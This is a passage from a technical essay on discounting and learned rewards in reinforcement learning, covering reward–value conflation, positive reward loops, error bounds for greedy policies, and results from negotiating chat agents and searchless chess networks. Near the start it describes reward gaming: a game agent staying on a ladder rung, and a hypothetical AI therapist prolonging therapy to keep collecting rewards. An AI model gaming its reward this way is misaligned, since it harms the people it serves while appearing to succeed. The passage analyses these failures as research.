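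According to Marklund and colleagues, two properties make an environment sensitive to conflation. The first is that some states have high rewards, but the learner cannot visit them often. The second is that other states have high value and are easy to revisit, but their rewards are well below average. In the running example, C is the first kind of state because it gives its reward once and then ends the problem. B is the second kind because the learner can stay there forever without receiving any reward.

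They find a similar pattern in an earlier experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a program learned from a reward model fitted to human feedback. The player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. The reward model gave high rewards for climbing, and the program stayed on the top rung.

They also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Persuading a patient to resist a compulsion for one minute is a step toward a cure, but a cured patient leaves therapy, which ends the rewards. A therapist trained to maximize its total reward for such steps might therefore repeat the one-minute exercise indefinitely.

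The therapist is hypothetical, and the theorem applies only to the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues also expect their definition to be too strict for real systems, where a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value.

Their result concerns a learner that maximizes long-run average reward, the opposite extreme from a discount of zero, so it is not an argument against a discount of zero. If a zero-discount learner in their example is rewarded for each action with the expected V* of the next state, then at the instrumental goal it compares 16.8 for staying with 18.9 for moving on, and moves on. In the common state it also tries to move on, because the instrumental goal has a higher value. It therefore follows the best policy, whereas the same rewards would lead the average-reward learner to the worst one.

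### Value in rewards learned from preferences

A reward model can learn value even when no one intends it to. The standard method assumes that people choose between two clips of behavior by the reward in each. Marklund and colleagues assume that people also care about where a clip ends, and so judge it by its rewards plus the V* of its last state.

If each clip shows one step from the same starting state, both clips have the same reward in that state, so the choice between them depends only on the values of the states reached. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and comparisons that link all the states, the fitted reward equals V* plus a constant. In their example, this leads the average-reward learner to the worst policy whenever M exceeds (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²). For ε = 1/15 that threshold is about 1.08, so the reward at the terminal goal needs to be only slightly larger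 than the penalty for the step toward it. With longer clips, the fitted reward is a mixture of reward and value.

*Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) suggests one possible remedy, which is to fit the reward and the value as two separate functions. An engineer could then give a long-horizon learner only the reward, and give a zero-discount learner the reward plus the discounted next-state value.

Knox and colleagues start from a similar view of people but reach a more reassuring result. They assume that people prefer the clip with better decisions, so the fitted function estimates the optimal advantage. If two clips start in the same state and actions have predictable results, this assumption implies the same choices as Marklund and colleagues' assumption. The fitted functions differ because Marklund and colleagues score each state, while Knox and colleagues score each action in each state.

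Even when each action has its own score, comparisons within one state cannot distinguish Q* from the optimal advantage, because the two differ only by a constant in that state. So if raters only compare replies to the same conversation, their choices don't determine how high the scores in one conversation should be relative to another. These relative levels don't affect a learner with a discount factor of zero, but they can determine whether a learner that adds up scores over several turns settles a question or drags it out.

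Comparing clips from different states provides more information, but if all clips have the same length, adding one constant to every score still doesn't change the predicted choices. Estimation errors can also raise the scores in particular states. Suppose the learned advantage is 2 too high for every action in B, so waiting scores 1.1 and investing scores 2. A learner with a discount of 0 still invests, but one with a discount of 0.9 waits, because waiting forever gives a discounted total of 11.

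Knox and colleagues studied this kind of error in their grid-world experiments. They compared a policy that took the action with the highest learned advantage against one that maximized the sum of learned advantages with a discount factor of 0.999. They predicted that the second policy would never finish if some loop through the grid had a positive total learned advantage, which hurts when the task should end. If every loop had a negative total, they predicted that the policy would finish, which hurts when it is better to continue.

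The two policies performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs, which covered 90 grid worlds and various amounts and kinds of preference data. The prediction was right in 73 of those 75 runs, and in the other two both policies were close to optimal. Treating advantages as rewards therefore usually did no harm, but Knox and colleagues could not tell in advance which learned functions would contain a positive loop.

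They reduced the problem by including clips that continue after the task has ended, when every further step is worth 0. This gives the learned scores a fixed reference point and brings the highest score in each state closer to 0. Without such clips, the policy that added up scores did poorly, but the greedy policy was not noticeably affected. They advise against subtracting the highest score in each state in practice, because this could change which policy is best if people were actually judging immediate reward.

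A standard learning algorithm did learn faster when its rewards were advantages learned from 100,000 noiseless preferences than when it used the true reward. But always choosing the action with the highest learned advantage requires no further learning.

### Rewards from human trainers

A person who rewards a program while it acts may also be judging more than the immediate result. A trainer who wants a robot to come closer might reward every step in the right direction, even though only arrival matters. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, tested which discount suits such rewards. Their programs learned to predict the trainer's reward for each action, then maximized the predicted rewards at various discounts.

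They expected trouble because trainers usually give more positive than negative reward in total. In earlier experiments with Tetris and with a car that must rock back and forth to climb a hill, 45 of 46 trainers had done so, and the other had given equal amounts. Some had been generous even to programs that could barely clear a line in Tetris.

If the rewards around a loop add up to more than zero, a learner with a discount of 1 can collect an unlimited total by circling forever, while reaching the goal stops the rewards. Knox and Stone call this the positive circuits problem, which they had also described in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*. A discount slightly below 1 may not help. At 0.99, a loop that gives 0.5 per step has a discounted return of about 50, which may be more than that of any route to the goal.

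In the car task, Knox and Stone trained programs on reward models fitted to 19 trainers, using 15 different discounts for each model. At a discount of 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance, and at 0.99, 18 did. The programs collected more predicted human reward as their driving got worse. However, the trainers had originally taught a program with a discount of 0 and may have adapted their rewards to it.

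A second experiment removed this bias by having the program use the same discount during training as in the test. People recruited online trained a simulated robot to find its way through a grid of 30 cells, where the shortest route took 19 steps. After exclusions, 42 trainers remained, divided among discounts of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 and 1.

The robot reached the goal five times within 300 steps less often as the discount factor rose. The difference from a discount factor of zero was statistically significant at 0.9 (p = 0.03) and 1 (p = 0.0006), but not at 0.7. In 35 of the 42 cases, the learned rewards contained at least one positive loop. Trainers tried to adapt, and most gave more punishment than reward at discount factors of 0.99 and above.

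These failures do not show that trainers were reporting Q*, because any reward that is positive on average can create such loops, even if it carries no information about the future. Rewards can be positive because they reflect value or because trainers are generous. Neither changes which action a zero-discount learner prefers, as long as it raises the reward for every action in a state equally.

Knox and Stone then changed the task so that reaching the goal sent the robot back to the start instead of ending its chance to collect reward. With 107 trainers, the success rate was about the same at all discount factors below 1, and was highest at 0.99.

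The far-sighted robots had also learned more about the task's purpose. Among robots that had mastered the route, 18 of the 19 trained at a discount of 0.99 could reach the goal from all ten cells off the best path. When Knox and Stone blocked that path, 9 of the 19 found another way. Only one of 14 did so at 0.9, and none did at lower discounts. A zero-discount learner depends on the trainer's judgment of each action, so it has little guidance when the situation changes and that judgment no longer applies.

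The success at a discount factor of 0.99 depended on a planner that could update all 30 cells many times between moves. A planner that mostly updated cells near the robot did much worse at the same discount factor (p = 0.0001), probably because positive rewards made familiar cells look better than unexplored ones. Updating every state is infeasible in larger problems, so Knox and Stone recommended learning with a discount factor of zero for the applications of the time and far-sighted learning as a goal for research.

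### Matching the discount to the reward

The more future value the reward already includes, the lower the learner's discount factor must be. In the table, γ is the discount factor of the original problem, and λ, as in Cheng and colleagues' method, is the share of future value that is not in the reward and that the learner must still find.

| What the reward contains | Learner's discount |
|---|---|
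| Only the immediate reward r | γ |
| r plus a share 1 − λ of the next state's discounted value | λγ |
| r plus all of the next state's discounted value | 0 |
| r plus a potential-based shaping term | γ |
| The optimal advantage | Any if exact; 0 if it may contain errors |

For language models, the discount that matters is the one between replies. Developers often train a model without discounting between the tokens of a reply, but as Knox and colleagues describe, the model receives the score only once, at the last token, so this doesn't count anything twice. Double counting begins when the training objective adds up the scores of successive replies.

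An engineer may not be able to tell from preference data which row of the table applies. Knox and colleagues point out that when people compare single actions, the standard method fits the same reward function whatever discount the engineer has in mind. One check is to compare the reward model's scores for situations with the same immediate result but different prospects. If the scores differ, they already include some future reward, and a learner that adds them up at the full discount will count that reward again.

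## How much return does an inaccurate estimate cost?

If a value estimate is off by at most ε in every state, a policy that acts greedily on it earns a return at most 2γε/(1 − γ) below the best possible. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, this bound is 18ε. The actual gap is often much smaller, because an error matters only if it changes which action scores highest. But a greedy policy favors actions whose values are overestimated, so an estimate can look accurate on logged data and still produce a bad policy.

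### The worst case for one greedy policy

*An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions* (Singh and Yee, 1994) proves that small errors in a value estimate cannot make a greedy policy arbitrarily bad. The proof slightly tightens a result from 1987.

Let V̂ be an estimate that is within ε of V* in every state. The learner uses one-step lookahead, so it maximizes r(s, a) + γE[V̂(s′)]. Suppose it picks action b in a state where a is the best action. Then b must have scored at least as well as a:

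r(s, b) + γE[V̂(s′) after b] ≥ r(s, a) + γE[V̂(s′) after a].

Replacing V̂ with V* turns both sides into true action values. Each side changes by at most γε, so

Q*(s, b) ≥ Q*(s, a) − 2γε.

The 2 is there because the estimate can be too high after b and too low after a. One greedy choice therefore costs at most 2γε. The learner may make such a mistake at every step, and its total loss is the discounted sum of what each choice costs (the same sum that gave the exact loss under shaping with V*):

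V*(s) − V^π(s) ≤ 2γε + γ × 2γε + γ² × 2γε + … = 2γε/(1 − γ).

If the reward is a direct estimate of Q*, as when each of a chat assistant's replies gets a score, the error in the scores is not multiplied by γ. The bound is then 2ε/(1 − γ), which Singh and Yee also proved. They interpret this to mean that the greedy policy does no worse than a policy that loses about twice the estimate's error at each step. These losses add up to more as the discount factor rises. At a discount factor of 0.99, the one-step lookahead bound is 198 times the error.

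The loss in the three-state example can equal the bound. Suppose the estimate is 9.5 for both B and C, whose true values are 9 and 10, so ε = 0.5. In B, waiting and investing both score 0.9 × 9.5 = 8.55, and a learner that breaks the tie by waiting will wait forever. Its return from B is 0 instead of 9, and this loss of 9 equals the bound, 18 × 0.5. A single wait lowers the return by only 0.9, but the learner waits at every step.

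A much larger error can cause a smaller loss in A. Investing there scores 0.9 × V̂(B), so the learner cashes once its estimate for B falls below 2.22. That is an error of 6.78, for which the bound allows a loss of up to 122. The actual loss is 8.1 − 2 = 6.1, because cashing ends the problem and the learner can make this mistake only once.

### Which errors matter

If the estimate for C is correct, the estimate for B can be between 2.22 and 10 without reducing the return, since the learner still invests in both states. The learner follows the best policy even when the estimate for B is 6 too low, but it waits forever if that estimate is 1.1 too high.

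Rawat calculates the bound for a problem with two states, low and high engine mileage. The owner can keep or replace the engine in each period, and the discount factor is 0.9. The best policy replaces the engine only at high mileage, and its value is 5.34 from low mileage and 4.31 from high. Rawat's estimate is the value of a policy that chooses at random, which is 1.34 from low mileage and 0.82 from high. The largest error is 4.01, so the bound is 72.1. The greedy policy on this estimate never replaces the engine, and its value is at most 2.31 below that of the best policy, about 3% of the bound.

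The bound is so loose here mainly because the estimate is too low by similar amounts in the two states, 4.01 and 3.49. Adding a constant to the value function does not change the greedy policy, as Petrik and Zilberstein (2010) point out in *Global Optimization for Value Function Approximation*. Adding 3.75 to the estimate in both states leaves an error of 0.26 in each and lowers the bound to 4.7, about twice the actual loss.

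| Estimate | Largest error | Bound | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| B and C both at 9.5 | 0.5 | 9 | 9 |
| B just below 2.22 | 6.78 | 122 | 6.1 |
| B at 3 | 6 | 108 | 0 |
| Engine, random policy's values | 4.01 | 72.1 | 2.31 |
| Engine, same values plus 3.75 | 0.26 | 4.7 | 2.31 |

In a problem that ends, the constant must also be added to the value after the end. An estimate that is 7 too low in A, B and C but correctly 0 after the end makes the learner cash in A.

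A policy can also fail completely while losing little return, as Singh and Yee warn. Suppose the only reward is 1 for reaching a goal 50 steps away. At a discount factor of 0.9, that reward is worth about 0.005 from the start, so a policy that never reaches the goal loses only that much.

### Why accuracy on logged data is not enough

An engineer can't compute ε, because it depends on the unknown V*. But given a model of the environment, they can measure how far the estimate is from satisfying Bellman's equation. This gap is called the Bellman residual, and its largest size over all states is

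δ = max over s of |max over a of (r(s, a) + γE[V̂(s′)]) − V̂(s)|.

Petrik and Zilberstein cite a bound by Williams and Baird that limits the loss to 2δ/(1 − γ), where δ is the largest residual. When the estimates for B and C are both 9.5 and the estimate for A is correct, δ is 0.95. The bound is then 19, while the actual loss is 9.

This guarantee requires a small residual everywhere, and a log may not cover everything. In another calculation with the engine, Rawat fits action values to data that never include replacing it at high mileage. If the estimate for that missing action is 10 too high, the other three estimates can satisfy their equations exactly and still be between 7.4 and 9.0 too high. These errors happen to be harmless, because replacing is the best choice at high mileage anyway. But if the missing estimate were more than 2.31 too low, keeping the engine would score higher, and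 the greedy owner would run it at high mileage forever. The residual on the logged data would be zero in both cases. (Jiang and colleagues report limits of coverage for their negotiating agents too.)

Even when the log contains every action, the average error gives little weight to rare ones. Suppose a log contains 1,000 choices in B, only one of which was to wait, and the estimate is exact except that it scores waiting 2 too high. The average squared error is 0.004, but waiting scores 10.1 and investing 9, so the greedy learner always waits in B.

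Petrik and Zilberstein give a formula for the loss from given starting states. It weights the residual in each state by how often the greedy policy visits that state, with later visits discounted. A learner that starts in A and then waits forever makes one visit to A and, after discounting, the equivalent of nine visits to B, regardless of how often each state appears in the log.

Errors are also more likely to matter when the learner has many actions to choose from, because the highest-scoring action tends to be one the predictor overestimates. Suppose an assistant samples 16 replies whose true effects on retention have a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and the predictor adds independent errors with a standard deviation of 3 points. If both are normally distributed, the highest-scoring reply has a predicted effect about 5.6 points above average and a true effect about 0.6 points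 above average. Choosing that reply still helps, but 90% of the predicted gain is error.

With more candidates, the predicted and true gains grow in the same proportion, unless the predictor's errors are larger for unusual replies, for which it had little data. In that case, adding candidates leads to more of those replies being picked, and the true gain can fall while the predicted gain keeps rising.

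Rawat describes an earlier finding of this kind for PPO, a common algorithm for training policies. The objective that PPO maximizes can keep improving while the actual return levels off or declines. In *TD-M(PC)²*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared the values learned by TD-MPC2 with the average return over 100 episodes. TD-MPC2 controls simulated robots by planning a few steps ahead and using a learned value for the rest. The values were 15% too high for a one-legged robot with four controls and 231% too high for a robot dog with 36. For a humanoid with 61 controls, they were 746% too high on one task and 2,159% on another.

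Lin and colleagues attribute much of this to a mismatch in the data. The planner chooses the actions, but the learned values describe a separate policy that would often act differently. If these values are too high in states the planner avoids, the planner collects no new data that would correct them. In their view, an ordinary greedy learner would go to an overrated state and discover the error. A learner trained on a fixed log would go there too, but its estimate would not change.

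### The loss over repeated rounds

The bound so far compares the estimate with V*, but an estimate fitted to logs approximates V^π. So even a perfect fit can be far from V*, as in the engine example, where the estimate was exact for the random policy. Policy iteration closes this gap over several rounds, but each new fit can introduce new errors.

Suppose the estimate in each round is within ε of the current policy's true values. Scherrer and Lesner (2012), in *On the Use of Non-Stationary Policies for Stationary Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes*, give the standard bound on the loss after many rounds:

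V* − V^π ≤ 2γε/(1 − γ)².

This is 180 times the error at a discount factor of 0.9, and 19,800 times at 0.99.

The denominator is squared because loss from one round carries over into later ones. A new policy is never worse than the last if the values are exact, but errors can make it worse by up to 2γε/(1 − γ). Each round multiplies the existing loss by γ but can add as much as 2γε/(1 − γ). In the worst case, the loss settles at 2γε/(1 − γ)², where these two effects balance.

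Scherrer and Lesner describe a textbook problem that reaches this limit. The learner is in a long row of states and can either stay or move toward the start. Staying incurs a penalty that grows further up the row, and moving incurs no penalty, so moving is always right. In each round, small errors make staying look as good as moving in just one state, which is one place further up the row than in the round before. With ε = 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the penalty for staying in that state approaches 18 per step, and the total discounted penalty for staying there forever approaches 180.

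Their remedy is to cycle through the last few policies instead of always using the newest. In the row of states, each policy makes its mistake in a different place, so the learner would incur the penalty once and then move on. If the estimates are fitted to a cycle of m policies, the bound falls to 2γε/[(1 − γ)(1 − γᵐ)]. With ten policies and a discount factor of 0.9, that is about 28 times the error instead of 180 times. For a chat assistant, this would mean switching between saved versions of the model from one reply to the next.

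A more flexible estimate may not prevent bad outcomes. *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification* (2020) shows that repeated rounds of evaluation and greedy improvement can settle on a suboptimal policy even when the estimate could represent the best policy and evaluate it without error on the states that policy visits.

### What deeper lookahead buys

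A learner with a model of the environment can search H steps ahead and score each plan by its discounted rewards plus γᴴV̂(s_H). The estimate's error then counts only γᴴ times as much in the score. With an exact model and a perfect search, the loss is at most

2γᴴε/(1 − γ).

This is because the first H − 1 steps of search can be treated as improving the estimate. Each step of exact calculation multiplies the estimate's largest error by at most γ, so the error falls to at most γᴴ⁻¹ε. The one-step bound then applies to the improved estimate.

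In the three-state example, a learner in A with H = 2 invests no matter how low its estimate for B is, as long as its estimate for C is correct. With H = 3, the search includes the payment of 10 itself.

The benefit of searching H steps ahead depends on how H compares with the effective horizon. At a discount factor of 0.9, the bound falls from 18 times the error with one step of search to about 12 times with five steps and 7 times with ten. At 0.99, increasing the search from one step to ten reduces the bound only from 198 to 181 times.

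*Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (Sikchi, Zhou and Held, 2020) analyzes the same trade-off when the model is also learned. It concludes that H steps of search reduce the effect of the estimate's error by at least a factor of γᴴ⁻¹, but adds a term for errors in the model. Its formula divides by 1 − γᴴ instead of 1 − γ, which gives a smaller bound. This bound is correct for a learner that completes all H planned steps before planning again, but not for one that replans after every action. Suppose H = 2 and the estimate is 0.56 too high for C and 0.56 too low for the value after the problem ends. A learner in B then plans to wait once and invest next, but after each wait it makes the same plan again. It loses 9, although the smaller bound allows a loss of only 4.8.

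Bhardwaj, Choudhury and Boots (2020), in *Blending MPC & Value Function Approximation for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, likewise find that the effect of model errors grows with H while the effect of value errors shrinks. Engineers usually know neither error, so they can't calculate the best H. Bhardwaj and colleagues instead average over all search depths up to H, favoring deep searches early in training, when the value estimate is poor, and shifting toward the estimate as it improves. In simulated robot tasks with deliberately wrong models, their method performed about as well as a planner with the correct model.

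Lookahead can also stabilize repeated rounds of fitting. *The Role of Lookahead and Approximate Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning* (Winnicki, Lubars and colleagues, 2021) studies a learner that follows each new policy for a few steps and relies on the old estimate after that. In an example resembling the earlier one with state values of w and 2w, the estimates grow without limit if the learner uses too few steps of both lookahead and following the policy. Enough steps of the two combined prevent this, and deeper lookahead also reduces the eventual loss.

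*Multiple-Step Greedy Policies in Online and Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes that multi-step choices have clearly outperformed one-step choices in practice in several systems, including ones that combine learned values with tree search. But those systems had a usable model. Without a model of its users, a chat assistant would have to try different replies on real people and wait for their answers. *Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) also cautions that a search using approximate values can improve its own objective without improving the true return.

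### Comparison with ordinary long-horizon reinforcement learning

Ordinary long-horizon reinforcement learning also often relies on a learned critic, so it has many of the same problems. In Q-learning, random errors on average push up the highest estimated value in the next state, and the overestimate spreads to earlier states. In Rawat's engine problem, errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5 raise the highest score at high mileage by 0.18 on average, or 79% of the true gap between the two actions.

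One remedy is to choose the action with one network and evaluate it with another. If their errors are partly independent, the second network is less likely to overrate the action the first chose. Rawat reports that this method cut overestimation by a factor of three to five on 49 Atari games and raised median performance by 20%. A company could train two retention predictors on different users, choose replies with one, and use the other to check how much of the predicted gain is real.

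The main difference is that a long-horizon learner can correct a wrong estimate from experience. Suppose again that the estimate for waiting in B is 10.1 instead of 8.1. A zero-discount learner with a fixed estimate receives a reward of 10.1 every time it waits, even though the payment never comes. A long-horizon learner that uses Q-learning receives 0 for each wait. If each update replaces the old estimate completely, the first wait lowers it to 0.9 × 10.1 = 9.09 and the second to 0.9 × 9.09 = 8.18. Investing is worth 9, so the learner then invests.

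A long-horizon learner trained on complete returns depends even less on its critic, because the critic's errors can add noise to the update but not bias, as with λ = 1 in generalized advantage estimation. At lower values of λ, the errors can bias the update, much as inaccurate value estimates contribute to the bias term in Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning.

Refitting the estimate in each round, as Jiang and colleagues do, gives a zero-discount learner some of the same protection. If the company collects new logs from the learner that waits forever, the returns after waiting are 0, and an estimate fitted to them gives waiting a much lower value than investing. In *TD(0) Leads to Better Policies than Approximate Value Iteration*, Van Roy also finds a theoretical benefit in fitting values with the most weight on states that the resulting policy visits, whereas a log from an older policy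 weights states differently.

How well a learner recovers from errors therefore depends more on how often its estimate is updated with new outcomes than on its own discount factor. Each update to the retention predictor takes at least 90 days, and the assistant may give replies that the predictor overrates throughout that time. A Q-learning program in a simulator can correct its critic after every step. But a fixed estimate gives the learner a stable target, whereas each update to a critic can also change the targets the critic is trained on. Rawat notes that most runs of a standard deep Q-learning program on 57 Atari games had temporary jumps of more than 10% in their value estimates.

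New data are also better at correcting overestimates than underestimates. A learner that overestimates B's value goes to B and collects data that correct the error. If it estimates the value below 2.22, it doesn't visit B unless it explores, so the error remains. This applies to both a zero-discount learner and a long-horizon learner that acts greedily on its critic.

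## Do trained systems show the predicted far-sightedness?

Zero-discount learners give up immediate gains for later ones when their reward is a learned estimate of long-term value. The best evidence comes from negotiating chat agents and live tests of podcast and video recommendations, because those studies changed the estimate's horizon while keeping the rest of the system nearly the same. Programs that play backgammon and chess show how well greedy choice on a value estimate can work, but there is usually no short-sighted version to compare them with.

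### Negotiating chat agents

Jiang and colleagues ran the most direct test on their negotiating agents. Their method, Iterative Policy Optimization (IterPO), works in rounds. The current agent holds a batch of conversations, and the researchers fit a value estimate to the returns. They then freeze the estimate and train the agent on single replies with GRPO, using the estimate to score eight sampled replies at each point in a conversation. This step needs no negotiating partner, because the score stands in for the rest of the conversation. The improved agent then holds new conversations, and the researchers fit a new estimate to them from scratch.

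The researchers used six negotiation games. In Craigslist, a seller and a buyer haggle over one price, and in Ultimatum, two players split a sum of money. In Deal or No Deal and CaSiNo, they divide items that each side values differently, without seeing the other's values. Job Interview and Alliance each involve five issues, such as salary and workplace. The agent's reward depends on how good the deal is for it, and it earns nothing without an agreement. Both sides were copies of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small language model, and only one of them was trained. Each round had 400 conversations (100 scenarios, each played four times), and they ran four rounds with three random seeds.

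The short-sighted baseline used the same procedure and settings, including a fitted estimate, but its estimate had a discount factor of 0 instead of 0.9. Its labels therefore contained only the reward directly after each reply. Both learners themselves had a discount factor of 0, so the comparison isolates the effect of the estimate's horizon.

The table shows the average discounted return in 100 scenarios that neither agent had trained on. The "best round" columns use the version of each agent that had earned the most during training.

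| Game | Untrained | Estimate's γ = 0, best round | Estimate's γ = 0.9, best round | γ = 0, last round | γ = 0.9, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Craigslist | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Ultimatum | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Deal or No Deal | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.70 |
| CaSiNo | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Job Interview | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
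| Alliance | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.51 |

In the best-round comparison, the longer horizon helped clearly in Alliance and probably in Deal or No Deal, where the gap of 0.12 is about twice its standard error. With three seeds, the gaps in Ultimatum and Job Interview could be due to chance, and the longer horizon made almost no difference in Craigslist and CaSiNo.

The Alliance result also depends on which version of the agent one tests. After the last round, the far-sighted agent's return had fallen from 0.65 to 0.51, below the baseline's. Jiang and colleagues point out that a company could keep the best version it has deployed. On the training scenarios, the agent's return fell much less, from 0.71 to 0.66, so the last version may have become too specialized to them. In Deal or No Deal, the baseline deteriorated instead.

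A repeat with a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, gave similar results. The longer horizon roughly doubled the return in Alliance, from 0.43 to 0.83, and raised it from 0.27 to 0.40 in Job Interview. In Deal or No Deal, the returns were about equal for the two horizons.

The baseline improved on the untrained agent in every game, because a reply that closes a deal earns its reward immediately. When the only issue is a price, closing quickly on good terms is most of the task, so a longer horizon helps little. It should help more when rejecting a poor offer could lead to a better one. If the estimate uses a discount factor of 0, accepting any offer scores higher than making a counteroffer that the partner won't accept in its next message, which is the same mistake as cashing in A for 2.

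### What the agents learned to do

Jiang and colleagues had another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, compare 300 pairs of conversations, each pair showing the same scenario before and after IterPO training. In Craigslist, the trained seller made fewer concessions and offered to split the difference in 9% of conversations, down from 31%. In Deal or No Deal, the trained model revealed the values of its items less often (57%, down from 71%) and used its partner's stated preferences more often (91%, up from 83%). It also traded items it valued less for items it valued more in 80% of conversations, up from 72%. In Job Interview, the share of conversations with a concession on the issue the other side cared about rose from 52% to 80%.

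In one Deal or No Deal scenario, the two sides had to divide three books, a hat and two balls. The hat was worthless to the trained agent but the most valuable item to its partner. Before training, the agents found a trade that suited both, then spent the rest of the conversation recalculating their scores and never closed the deal. After training, once the partner had stated its preferences, the agent proposed to keep the books and one ball. The partner accepted, and each side got items worth 8 points.

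No one had programmed or rewarded these tactics specifically. But the comparison is between trained and untrained agents, so it doesn't show how much of the change came from the longer horizon. The baseline would also have rewarded the proposal in the example, since the partner accepted it in the next message.

The conversations were also short. After a scripted opening, each lasted at most ten messages, five of them from the trained agent. By the fourth round, conversations in most games averaged three to five messages, so the agent often chose only one or two replies. The scripted openings usually included a question about what the partner wanted. The benefit of such a question comes later, and a far-sighted agent would otherwise have to learn to ask it.

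In Alliance, both sides always scored highest with the first option on every issue, although they were told in the instructions that their preferences probably conflicted. A system could therefore earn a higher return by discovering that the two sides' interests coincided, without any skill in bargaining.

The partner was a language model that behaved the same way in every round, but real users differ from one another and may change how they respond once they know the agent. The method also needs some successes to learn from. If the untrained agent almost never reaches a deal, nearly all the labels are zero and the estimate doesn't separate good replies from bad ones. The estimate is also unreliable for kinds of reply the agent rarely gives.

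Even so, 400 conversations per round were enough for a useful estimate. A retention predictor would need far more conversations, because a single reply affects retention much less than a single offer can affect a negotiation.

The experiments don't establish that IterPO matches full long-horizon reinforcement learning. In all six games, it did better than PPO trained on whole conversations, but that version of PPO could only reuse each round's logged conversations during an update, without holding new ones. In CaSiNo, two other multi-turn methods reached 0.53 and 0.54, well above IterPO's 0.45.

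### Backgammon and chess

In the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro of IBM built TD-Gammon, a neural network that learned to evaluate backgammon positions by playing against itself, using temporal-difference learning. Version 1.0 chose its moves greedily. It looked one step ahead at the positions it could reach on its current roll and picked the one with the best estimate. The only reward came at the end of the game. The program lost to some of the world's best players by only 13 points over 51 games.

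Later versions of TD-Gammon searched two or three moves deep and came closer to the top players, but they also had more training, so their results don't show how much the deeper search contributed. TD-Gammon shows that one-step lookahead can produce strong play over a long game. Tesauro had no matching program with a short-sighted estimate, however, so the results don't isolate the effect of the estimate's horizon.

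Chess is a harder test because a good move may lead to an advantage only through a precise sequence of later moves. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a network to predict the value of every legal move. They took positions from ten million games on the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine, estimate the chance of winning after each possible move. These estimates served as about 15 billion training labels. The network played by choosing the move with the highest predicted value, without searching through later positions.

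The largest network, with 270 million parameters, reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, where a solution counted only if the whole sequence of moves was correct. Memorization can't explain these results, because almost every game soon reaches a position that was not in the training data. The network picked each move separately, so it could complete a sequence only if its estimates already reflected what would follow.

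The long horizon came from Stockfish, which searches many moves ahead to produce its estimates. Ruoss and colleagues did not train a network on short-sighted labels, such as the value of the pieces captured on the next move, but they did vary the accuracy of the estimate while keeping the labels and the greedy rule the same. In a tournament between programs, a network with 9 million parameters had a rating of 2025, one with 136 million had 2259, and the largest had 2299. Stockfish, choosing moves by the values used as labels, reached 2711. The network's errors probably explain most of the remaining gap, although Stockfish also had the history of each game.

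The tournament also included two programs that normally combine learned values with search, AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero. Using only their value networks, they were rated 1992 and 2418. With 400 simulated lines of play before each move, they reached 2470 and 2858. A difference of this size means the version with search would score about 93% against the version without it. The search also used a second network that suggests promising moves, so the gain isn't due to depth alone. Still, deeper lookahead helped a lot even with a very good estimate, as one would expect from the error bounds.

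Predicting values was more effective than imitating Stockfish's best moves. Among small networks, the value predictor solved 83% of a smaller set of puzzles, while the imitator solved 66%. Further tests suggested that this was mainly because the value predictor had more training data. Each position provides a value for every legal move, about 30 on average, but only one best move to imitate.

### Where the chess network failed

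The network had two weaknesses that follow from how its values were defined. The first is hidden state. A chess game is drawn if the same position occurs three times, but the network's only input was the current position, so it could not detect an approaching repetition. Ruoss and colleagues added a check that scored a move as a draw if it would produce a position for the third time, but the network still could not plan to avoid being forced into such a draw.

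The second weakness resembles waiting in state B when the estimate has a discount factor of 1. The labels gave every forced win a value of 100%, whether it took three moves or five. The network was therefore not trained to favor the faster win, and it could switch between winning plans without finishing any of them. Sometimes it drew or even lost a game that it had been certain to win. A discount factor slightly below 1 would have given the faster win a higher value, provided the network could predict such small differences. Ruoss and colleagues instead let Stockfish choose among the top five moves when all of them scored above 99%, so the network's play in won positions was not entirely free of search.

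Against other programs on Lichess, the network's rating was 2299, about 600 points lower than against people. People often resign in lost positions, while programs play on and give the network more chances to waste its advantage. Programs may also punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely. The ratings of people and programs may not be comparable either, because the two groups rarely play each other.

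*Stop Regressing* (2024) later improved on these results by using the same setup with different training labels. The network predicts which of many narrow ranges a move's value falls into, and the new labels gave partial credit to neighboring ranges. With this change, the network matched AlphaZero running 400 simulations on the puzzles. Ruoss and colleagues adopted the same labels for their final networks.

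The Leela team aimed for playing strength instead of copying an existing engine. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes their networks, which are designed specifically for chess. Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that these networks play better than their own at a similar size and need less computation. One of the Leela networks found the only move that held a draw in a position with a fortress, a defensive setup that the stronger side can never break through. Engines that search have trouble with fortresses because the draw only becomes apparent after a very long sequence of moves.

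A newer Leela network, BT4, plays at grandmaster level without search, according to *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026). It won all five games against a human player rated above 2100. But BT4 chose its moves in these games with its policy network, which outputs move probabilities directly and learned them from games played with search. The result shows that a network can play far-sighted chess in a single pass, but it doesn't show that choosing moves greedily by a value estimate produces such play.

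### Recommendations ranked by long-term value

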